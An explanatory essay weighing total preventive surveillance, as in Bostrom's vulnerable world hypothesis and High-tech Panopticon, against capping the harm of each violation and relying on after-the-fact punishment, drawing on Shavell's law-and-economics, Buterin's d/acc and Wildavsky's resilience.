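# Capping worst-case damage so that punishment after the fact and light enforcement are enough

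## Preventing violations or punishing them afterwards

A legal system can make a dangerous act impossible, or it can leave people free to act and punish those who break the rules. The economist Steven Shavell (2003) illustrates this choice in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* with a reservoir and a car. A town may fence its reservoir because polluters are hard to catch and a fence costs less than posting guards around the water. A police officer in the passenger seat of every car could stop all speeding and illegal turns, but this would be "absurdly expensive", so states let people drive and penalize bad driving and the harm it causes.

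Punishment after the fact works tolerably on the roads partly because one bad driver rarely kills more than a few people. If one violation of some other rule could kill millions, punishing the culprit would come too late. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that a civilization whose technology makes mass destruction easy may need enough surveillance to stop almost every attempt. The counter-argument is that if defenses could limit the damage from any one violation to a level society can survive, society could keep relying on deterrence and investigation and let some violations through, as it does on the roads.

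### When the law steps in

Shavell distinguishes three times at which the state can intervene. It can act before the deed, by fencing a reservoir, refusing a nuclear power plant its license or taking a gun from someone about to fire. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, so a hotel without sprinklers pays a fine even if it never burns, and a person who shoots at someone and misses still goes to prison. Or it can wait for harm, as courts do when they award damages after an accident. A fence works even on people who do not care about penalties, whereas fines and prison deter only people who foresee the penalty and mind it.

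For Shavell, the best time to intervene is the one that maximizes the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm they do and the cost of enforcing the law. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that affect this total when comparing lawsuits with safety rules. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, extended the comparison to criminal enforcement, injunctions and corrective taxes.

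One factor is how much the state knows about a danger compared with the people who create it. The less it knows, the later it should step in. An official may have no idea how likely anyone is to step on a particular exposed wire. An injury is evidence that the wire was dangerous, and penalizing the injury leaves the choice of precautions to the person who knows the site. When the state knows more, it should step in earlier. If a health agency has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer who sprays it has not, the threat of a later penalty cannot influence the farmer, so a ban makes sense, or a warning if it would reach the people concerned. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes a related argument about AI, that regulators cannot reliably foresee harms that appear only once a system is in use, and that legal scholars have nonetheless given little attention to what should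 happen after a harm.

Punishment after the fact also depends on whether the authorities can find the offender. Someone who pollutes a reservoir at night will probably get away with it, so the legal penalty does little to deter them.

The offender must also be able to pay. In Shavell's example, an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and causes harm of 1,000 one time in ten. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society would rather the act did not happen. If courts impose a penalty only when harm occurs, someone who owns 300 will go ahead, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 300 costs 30 on average, which is less than 50. The threat deters only people who own at least 500. If offenders were certain to be fined 100 for the act itself, whether or not it caused harm, the fine would deter anyone who owns at least 50. The assets needed for deterrence equal the offender's gain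 divided by the chance of punishment, so if the police caught only half the offenders, the thresholds would double to 1,000 and 100. Lawyers call people who cannot pay for the harm they cause *judgment-proof*, and the threat of having to pay deters them too little.

The last consideration is administrative cost, which can favor either prevention or punishment afterwards. A fence is a cheap way to prevent harm, but checking all dangerous behavior would be ruinously expensive, because most of it never hurts anyone. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge every icy sidewalk and careless turn, their caseload would be at least a thousand times that of the present accident courts, which handle only cases where someone was harmed.

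Together, the four considerations imply roughly the law that already exists. When a crane drops its load on a passer-by, the victim can usually learn who was responsible, and the firm usually has assets or insurance, so the law relies mainly on lawsuits after the fact. A nuclear accident could injure tens of thousands of people and cause far more harm than the plant's owner could pay for, and many years later nobody could tell which cancers the leak had caused. States therefore regulate nuclear plants before anything goes wrong. Shavell describes much of this match between theory and existing law as conjecture. He also notes that the methods often work together: a restaurant must install sprinklers, and its owner can still face a lawsuit over oily rags that no inspector saw.

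In this scheme, the size of the harm matters mainly through the ability to pay, not as a separate factor, since an owner who could cover a small accident could not cover a huge one. Reducing the damage an activity can do makes it less like the nuclear plant and more like the crane in this respect. But it doesn't make the culprit easier to find or improve the state's knowledge of the danger.

### The basic terms

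The *harm ceiling* is the most damage that one successful violation can do, given the defenses in place. A treatment plant between the reservoir and the taps lowers the ceiling because fewer people fall ill if a polluter still gets over the fence. The total damage over a year also depends on how many violations succeed.

*After-the-fact punishment* means fines, damages or imprisonment that follow a forbidden act or its harm. The term covers both of Shavell's later times of intervention, so it is broader than it may sound. A state that outlaws possession of some dangerous material can punish a plotter long before an attack, because possession is itself the forbidden act. Shavell treats each offender as choosing a single act, but admits that the categories blur when there is a series of acts, since the police may stop a shooting by responding to someone who brandishes a gun. Arresting a plotter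 for illegal preparation likewise prevents the next act by punishing an earlier one.

*Light enforcement* means relying on investigation and punishment after the fact, and accepting that some violations will succeed. States already treat very serious crimes this way, though "accepting" may not be the right word. Bostrom observes in a note that rape and murder continue even in highly functional states that try to prevent them.

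*Total preventive surveillance* means monitoring everyone closely enough to stop almost every attempted violation before it succeeds. Putting a police officer in every car would do this for driving. Fences also prevent violations, but they do so without watching anyone, so a society that rejects total surveillance can still build them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for capping the damage and then enforcing lightly rests on four claims.

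1. **Defenses can bound the harm.** The bound has to hold in the worst case, against people who look for a way around it; a low average is not enough. Bostrom allows for the possibility. In his account, a period of vulnerability to some technology ends when it becomes reasonably affordable to stop that technology from causing unacceptable damage. He adds that for nuclear weapons no such protection may be possible.

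2. **Bounded harm leaves courts and police standing.** A threat of punishment is empty if nobody will be there to carry it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between AI developers, states the extreme case: a liability that falls due only when humanity is destroyed has no effect, since no one would be alive to pay. The remedy it proposes is to attach the penalty to an earlier event, such as deploying an unsafe system without independent safety certification, and to make the developer deposit the money beforehand. In Shavell's terms this punishes the act and does not wait for the harm.

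3. **Most potential violators respond to penalties.** This keeps the number of attempts down. It does not have to be true of everyone. *Undeterrable actors*, people who would act whatever the penalty, will sometimes succeed, and then the ceiling is all that limits the damage.

4. **The remaining harm costs less than total surveillance.** The remaining harm is the number of violations that succeed multiplied by the damage each one does. On the other side of the comparison stand the money that surveillance takes, the privacy people lose, and the risk that a government turns the system against its own citizens.

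The second claim is much easier to satisfy than the fourth. A large country could lose a city and still have working courts, but hardly anyone would accept losing a city every year in exchange for privacy. A ceiling that preserves the institutions of punishment may therefore still be far too high. The claims can also partly compensate for each other, because a society with a lower ceiling can tolerate more undeterrable actors and depends less on how well penalties work.

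### Bostrom on small harms

Bostrom agrees that punishment afterwards is enough when each violation does little damage. In a scenario he calls "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of the roughly three degrees actually forecast. Emissions would then threaten civilization, but he does not think the authorities would have to stop individual polluters in advance. Dangerous concentrations take time to build up, the state can hold polluters to account later, and "it is tolerable if a few of them slip through the cracks".

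The total harm in this scenario is as bad as in the ones for which Bostrom wants near-perfect prevention, but each person can cause only a tiny part of it. A polluter who escapes punishment adds a negligible amount to the warming, whereas one person who escapes the police with a city-destroying weapon destroys a city. So Bostrom's demand for stopping violations in advance depends heavily on how much damage each violation can do, which is what a harm ceiling limits.

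Polluters are an easy case for two other reasons. The damage accumulates slowly, which gives courts time to act. Polluters also want money or convenience, so a large enough fine deters them, whereas Bostrom expects that only people with quite unusual values would blow up a city despite severe consequences for themselves. He adds that states must first agree on the rules, and he doubts they would without stronger global governance.

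In the climate scenario, one car's exhaust can do only limited damage, without anyone having to cap it. Engineers and health officials might not be able to set a comparably low cap on the damage from a deliberately released pathogen, and most of the disagreement is about cases of that kind.

### Three views

Those who want to **stop every attempt** doubt that defenses will be ready in time or keep working, and they point out that penalties do not deter the most dangerous people. Bostrom, who makes the main argument, writes that if individuals could each destroy a city, states would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing to do so. He leaves open whether such a system would be desirable overall.

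The alternative is to **limit the damage and tolerate some violations**. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for technologies that favor defense over attack without giving central authorities more power. His political reason is that liberal and democratic institutions do best when defense is easy. When it is hard, he expects conflict and eventually rule by the strongest. He wants to avoid centralized control such as Bostrom's "freedom tag", a camera and microphone that everyone would wear around the neck, because he thinks the center is often a source of danger itself. For AI, the first regulatory strategy he considers is liability after harm. He grants that users may be too poor to pay for a catastrophe, or impossible to identify, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI models or offer them as a service. In *AI as Normal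 Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks.

**Chokepoint monitoring** is a position between these two. It means watching only the few suppliers, materials or facilities that a dangerous act must pass through. Shavell's example is a tollgate at the mouth of a tunnel that turns back trucks with hazardous cargo, so nobody needs to follow the trucks. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that the public could not buy DNA synthesis machines. He considers this partial protection that would help in some scenarios, perhaps only for a time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor criticize nonproliferation, the effort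 to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer defenses spread across society.

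## The case for stopping every attempt

The case for total preventive surveillance depends on a kind of invention that may never exist, one that would let an ordinary person cause mass destruction with ordinary materials. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial), some are gray (moderately harmful or mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom credits luck, because people do not look at a ball's color before drawing it and cannot put it back afterwards.

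### Easy nukes

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

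Szilard could have asked his colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the secret. The United States could have banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason, some would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Controlling the materials would have been no easier. No government can abolish metal. If one confiscated batteries and stopped glassmaking, people would hide batteries, and there would still be broken panes everywhere.

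People would use the bomb out of nihilism, for extortion or revenge, or to see what would happen. Bostrom imagines governments responding with on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials, rewards for informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble another bomb. Even in the optimistic scenario, people who had opposed surveillance would end up under a harsher form of it, after many cities had been destroyed.

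### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalizes this story. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
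- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted the point at which the harm outweighs reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes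 that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The 15 percent is a total that one attack or thousands could reach. Two variants of the thought experiment show how much depends on the damage each attack does. In the first, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this quite amounts to a civilizational vulnerability. In the second, a team of the same size and skill also works for a year, but it produces a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. He expects civilization would probably not last more than a few years. The task is equally difficult in both variants, so the difference between them is the most harm one attack can do.

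### Why deterrence fails

Destroying a city is already illegal everywhere, and almost nobody would want to do it. Bostrom worries about the few people who would do it whatever the penalty, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual. He suspects that they number more than one in a million, though he gives no data. One in a million would be 8,000 people today. If each attack killed a million people, 1,200 successful attacks would cross his threshold for devastation.

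Even if the police were certain to catch all 8,000, the threat of punishment would not deter them, because by definition they would accept the penalty. On the roads, a state can make up for weak penalties by catching more offenders, or for poor detection by punishing harder, but neither change would deter someone who does not care what happens afterwards.

Bostrom also doesn't expect much from reducing the number of such people. He estimates that halving it would lower the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers death tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore lie anywhere in a range of several powers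 of ten. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2). This would avert disaster in about a tenth of cases if the range spans three powers of ten, and in a twentieth if it spans six.

The same arithmetic applies to defenses. Halving the damage from each attack would help no more than halving the number of attackers, so a harm ceiling has to cut that damage by a factor of ten or a hundred to make much difference here.

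### The High-tech Panopticon

If threats do not work on the residual, the state has to physically stop them before they do the damage. Bostrom illustrates how it might do so with the *High-tech Panopticon*. Everyone wears a freedom tag, which streams encrypted video and audio to computers. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation, request a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Only the small fraction of people who carry on after repeated warnings face arrest or some other penalty.

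People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests another version, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized clip and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves investigation. He chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

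He does not estimate what such a system would have cost in 2019. He says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money at that price even if nobody ever attempted mass destruction, because, if it worked as intended, it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and cut spending on police, courts and prisons.

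Expertise may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that the chatbot complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. One request was for a system to run facial recognition on 500 camera feeds at once. Such advice makes a system cheaper to design, but someone would still have to pay for billions of devices and the people who watch the feeds.

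Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or something equally reliable. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. He therefore pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to force such states to comply.

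Opponents fear this same power. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, expect AI-powered mass surveillance to undermine the foundations of democratic societies, and they call for bans on facial recognition and strict limits on tracking and data retention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance among the technologies that could let a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time, but adds that it could help stop bioterrorists and coup plotters. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people guarded and conventional.

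### False alarms

Even a very good detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, and that the detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 7,920 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter caught. If plotters were ten times rarer, the ratio would be about 10,000 to one. So if Bostrom's figure of one in a million is too high, we should expect fewer attacks but more false alarms for each plotter caught.

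Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities to easy nukes, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This fits with another policy he mentions, detaining anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He is predicting what frightened people would support, not arguing that they would be right. Even so, the detector would detain ten times as many innocent people per plotter as his ratio allows. To meet the ratio, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000, which would still put some 800,000 innocent people in detention.

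The best reply is that an alarm can lead to a check instead of an arrest. In the Panopticon, an officer can begin by asking the wearer what is going on. If such checks cleared 90 percent of the innocent people and none of the plotters, the ratio of innocent people to plotters would fall from 1,000 to one to 100 to one. If they cleared 99 percent, it would fall to 10 to one. Bostrom mentions other mild responses too. The state could bar people under weak suspicion from buying the relevant equipment and materials, or require tags only for people on a list of "heightened concern".

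Checks would also take fairly little work. If each took ten minutes, 170,000 officers could complete 8 million in one working day. If the detector's 0.1 percent error rate is per year, that day would cover a whole year's mistakes. If it is per day, the same officers would have to do checks full-time, every day, and an average innocent person would have to explain themselves about once every three years.

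The reply does not address the 80 plotters whom the detector misses. If each of them killed a million people, 80 million would die. That is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it would still be a failure. The state could catch some of the 80 by making the detector more sensitive, but the detector would then also flag more innocent people.

### Why the system would have to come first

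Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the Panopticon if construction began only after a black ball appeared. The system would take many years to build and make reliable, and winning political support for it would take even longer. But the state might have only days or hours of warning. In Bostrom's example, a leading laboratory published an article last week, and a blogger is now posting a way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction.

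There might be no earlier hint, either. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have essentially never seen a fire, and they would find it absurd that one could consume everything in its path. Once their chemists understood the reaction, such a fire would be trivial to start.

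Expert assessments of the biological risk from AI have already changed quickly. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* recounts that in December 2024 a review by researchers from several universities and companies found no immediate biological risk from language models. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. This was a change in forecast, not an attack, but it happened within a few months, while Bostrom's system would take years to build.

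In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis, partly because he thinks governments can move faster than Bostrom assumed. He cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments mobilized quickly and enforced harsh restrictions. He has a fair point about political will, but governments could order people to stay at home using police forces they already had, whereas the Panopticon needs new hardware for every person on Earth and software that reliably recognizes a plot. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* draws the opposite lesson, complaining that the pandemic prompted neither a shutdown of risky virus research nor massive investment in fast defenses. That complaint counts against harm ceilings as much as against surveillance, since defenses must also be in place before the attack.

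Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. To make that harder, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information they need. Nielsen has a similar hope for what he calls provably beneficial surveillance.

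Bostrom also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. The aftermath of September 11, 2001 partly supports him. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the United States overreacted to a risk that was small next to everyday causes of death, and its new security measures have outlasted the fear and have been used against domestic threats. But because those measures lasted and spread, they are also a reason to worry about a system that a government builds calmly and promises not to use.

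### Technologies that may have no defense

Barak is also optimistic because defenders could discover dangerous technologies first. If AI systems that do what people intend stay well ahead of those that do not, he expects them to make these discoveries early enough for society to prepare.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, disagreed in the comments. He expects superhuman AI to compress about a hundred years of technological progress into five and to produce many very lethal technologies. To be safe, the world would need a workable defense against every one of them in time. If it had a 95 percent chance of surviving each of ten independent threats, its chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 percent.

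In an exchange under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak objected that attackers do not have an infinite advantage, and Scher agreed that they probably don't for the vast majority of dangerous technologies. But a defense can be possible in principle and still be beyond a civilization's abilities, as deflecting an asteroid would have been in 1825. Scher added that conventional defense against some technologies might be practically unachievable, so that something like mass surveillance would be necessary. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different physical state. If someone could start it, there might be no way to stop it, and the only protection would be to keep everyone from trying.

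Vacuum decay is about as favorable an example as one could pick, but it shows only that a technology that can't be defended against is conceivable. Biology is the more practical worry. In another thread under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that there was no clear account of how to defend fully against one type of engineered organism. He thought that defense might not be at a great disadvantage in the long run, but that it could require something as burdensome as having everyone live inside a maximum-containment laboratory. A harm ceiling that required this would restrict people's lives more than a freedom tag. Barak, who says he is no expert in biology, replied that society would have a good chance if a hundred defenders worked against each attacker. Greenblatt suspected that even a hundred might be too few.

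One can be pessimistic about defense without proposing to watch everybody. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that Buterin's strategy of investing heavily in defense would work, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. They instead propose building the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, mainly by controlling the specialized chips it requires.

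### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He spends almost no space on the downsides of surveillance and world government, which he considers well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are minor. He claims that the hypothesis gives a reason in favor of both, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

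His reason also supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. It does not justify policing opinions or minor offenses. A government would have to use the Panopticon much more broadly to get the savings on ordinary crime that help make it look affordable.

Surveillance is not the only way out in Bostrom's account either, since a vulnerability closes once people can affordably keep the damage to an acceptable level. Someone could therefore accept the whole hypothesis and still oppose the Panopticon, if good enough defenses arrived in time. Bostrom wants protective technologies to come before destructive ones where possible, and recommends favoring work on outbreak monitoring, public health and air filtration. He doubts that these would cover every case, because some technologies might continue to favor destruction over defense however far both advance.

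## The case for limiting the damage and tolerating some violations

Nobody can tell in advance which inventions will turn out to be dangerous. Bostrom takes this as a reason to build the means of stopping every attempt before anyone needs them. An older view of risk is that people will fail to foresee many dangers, so they should put much of their effort into surviving the ones they miss.

### Errors a society can survive

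The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out this view in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which contrasts two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Wildavsky described it as "a mode of control by a central mind", as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book. *Resilience* means recovering from errors and coming out better prepared. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

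He was defending trial and error, in which people accept small dangers to avoid or reduce big ones. He opposed "trial without error", the rule that nobody may introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it might create. This rule can block almost anything, since almost anything new could do some slight harm to someone. It also keeps people ignorant, because they discover many hazards only by running into them. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a free society as one in which very many people take small risks. Some of them are harmed, and the rest learn what to avoid.

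Learning from attacks works only if people survive them. Suppose that after each successful attack, defenders learn enough to halve the damage of the next one. The total damage can never exceed twice that of the first attack (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). If the first attack kills 1,000 people, fewer than 2,000 will die in all. If it kills a billion, the world has almost reached Bostrom's threshold for devastation before the defenders have learned anything. Limiting the damage of the first attack therefore requires defenses that are already in place.

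Wildavsky had acknowledged this exception ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) observed that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened. But if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, they wrote, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". A pathogen that kills billions after one release is such a difficulty. If a harm ceiling could reduce the toll to thousands, people could learn from a release.

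Building defenses requires some foresight, but much less than intercepting a plot. Someone who installs an air filter has to expect that some germ will spread through the air, but doesn't have to know which germ or who will release it. A review from the Cato Institute singles out Wildavsky's chapters on how the human body overcomes infections and how ecosystems recover from disruption. The immune system is a good example of a general defense because it can fight germs it has never encountered, though some people die of their first infection.

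### Defensive acceleration

Buterin first made his case for defensive technologies in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. It introduced the term "d/acc", short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. In his follow-up, *d/acc*, he likens what he wants to democratic Switzerland rather than to the lords and castles of medieval feudalism.

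He fears that where defense is hard, someone will offer protection and then stay in power permanently. Covid is his main evidence that central authorities can be dangerous. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash. He adds that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, though nobody has proved this.

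People on both sides of the argument about AI liked the 2023 essay. Buterin said in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that this was because he had taken two fears seriously. One is that AI will kill everyone. The other is that an organization powerful enough to prevent this will become a world government that nobody can escape.

His most detailed example of a harm ceiling is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media caught the previous two threats early, and neither spread. This time a prediction market, where people bet on future events, gives a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. One day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes of indoor air. A vaccine that any modern medical facility can make is weeks away.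 At first most people do nothing and rely on their buildings' existing filters and ventilation. Later, about 60 percent put on a mask if their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over within two months, although simulations suggest that it might have been five times worse than Covid if it had happened twenty years earlier.

An outbreak grows if its *reproduction number*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Buterin gives no figures for this number, but his 60 percent compliance figure implies a limit. Even if the people who follow the protocol never infect anyone, the other 40 percent still can. If people mix at random, the protocol therefore reduces the number by at most 60 percent, so the outbreak dies out only if the number would be below 2.5 without the protocol (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). If each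 case would lead to six others in a badly ventilated world, filters and ventilation would have to bring that below 2.5 on their own before voluntary precautions could end the outbreak.

Once the reproduction number is below 1, a release has a ceiling that can be calculated. If 100 people catch the virus at the start and each case leads to 0.8 others on average, the expected total is 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 cases. At 0.95, it is 2,000. Above 1, the formula no longer applies, because the outbreak keeps growing until it runs short of people to infect. A small weakness in the defenses can therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, and an attacker who infects ten times as many people at the start causes ten times as many cases. Buterin's fictional scenario describes a society that gets through an outbreak without arresting any of the 40 percent of people who ignore the advice, though it doesn't show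 whether real defenses could do as well.

The society of 2042 still does a good deal of monitoring. It tests sewage and air and analyzes what people post online. Buterin wants cryptography to let people contribute their air readings without revealing anything else about themselves. Apart from the social media analysis, the monitoring targets germs, and nobody has to classify what people are doing with their hands, as the software behind Bostrom's freedom tag would.

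### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

For AI, the usual alternative to resilience is to keep the most capable systems out of most people's hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could do this for long. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so the controls would have to become harsher over time to remain effective. If the controls did work, many applications would depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as Windows computers in the 2000s shared flaws that let worms spread worldwide. A government that relied on secrecy would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

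Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses where an attack does its damage. A language model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training help whether a person or a model wrote the message. For bioterrorism, however, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment and screening purchases. These measures help with or without AI, but they work by keeping dangerous things out of most people's hands. So they too rely partly on a chokepoint where the possible harm is greatest.

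They also argue from legitimacy. A liberal state, they write, should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Licenses and surveillance limit freedom in this way, while paying for defenses does not. They would not let a probability estimate settle the matter, because there is no record of similar events or precise model from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is hard to calculate for much the same reasons. If a terrorist destroyed a city with a homemade weapon, the danger would no longer be controversial and the objection to surveillance would lose most of its force, but by Bostrom's account it would then be too late to start building the surveillance system.

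In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave plenty of time to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend resilience on less favorable assumptions, namely that AI will keep improving quickly and that highly capable models will remain widely available. They still think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They recommend a broad portfolio of defenses centered on resilience, which they call "the most neglected component today".

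But slow organizations are a problem for defenders too. Hospitals have to update their computers, landlords have to improve their ventilation, and regulators have to approve vaccines, while an attacker can often act without waiting for any of them. A society therefore has to work at becoming resilient. Kapoor and his colleagues recognize the difficulty. They say that institutions need serious reform, and they want to find out, for instance, how to make drug testing faster.

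Resilient societies still need investigators. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), combines prevention and detection with preparation for an attack that gets through. It also treats attribution, the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out, as a form of deterrence.

### The value of imperfect enforcement

A separate argument for tolerating violations is that some of them do good, because laws can be wrong and people who disobey them help to reveal this.

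When the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike wrote *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), Colorado and Washington had just legalized marijuana, and Minnesota had just legalized same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had made gay relationships illegal until 2001. Marlinspike imagines that police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s. Nobody there would have tried marijuana or seen a same-sex couple, and he doubts that voters would have wanted to legalize marijuana or same-sex marriage. He argues that free speech would not have been enough, because people learn what they want largely from experience.

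Minnesotans might have learned from places with different laws, but a worldwide system that enforced the same rules everywhere would leave no such places to learn from.

Marlinspike also worries about selective punishment. US federal criminal law runs to about 27,000 pages, and possessing a lobster below a certain size can be a federal crime. If nearly everyone breaks some obscure law, authorities who can see everything can punish anyone they choose. The Hannah Arendt Center's *We All Should Have Something to Hide* (2021) quotes the journalist Anna Wiener summarizing his view that enforcing laws should be difficult.

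In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the law professor Michael Rich examines what he calls *impossibility structures*, government measures that, like Shavell's fence, aim to make an offense effectively impossible. In the 1970s, for example, US regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened the seatbelt. People complained about "Big Brotherism", and Congress barred the regulators from requiring it. Rich lists preventing beneficial crimes and stifling debate about the law among the possible drawbacks of such measures.

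Rich does not think anyone has a right to commit crimes. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* reports his view that perfect prevention may be good policy for strict-liability offenses, which require no guilty intent, but is too great a threat to freedom of thought for most other offenses. Oddly, this distinction seems to put mass murder, which requires intent, among the offenses that the state should not make impossible, unless it is one of the exceptions that "most" allows for. A rule for extreme dangers would have to consider how much harm an offense can do as well as the offender's intent.

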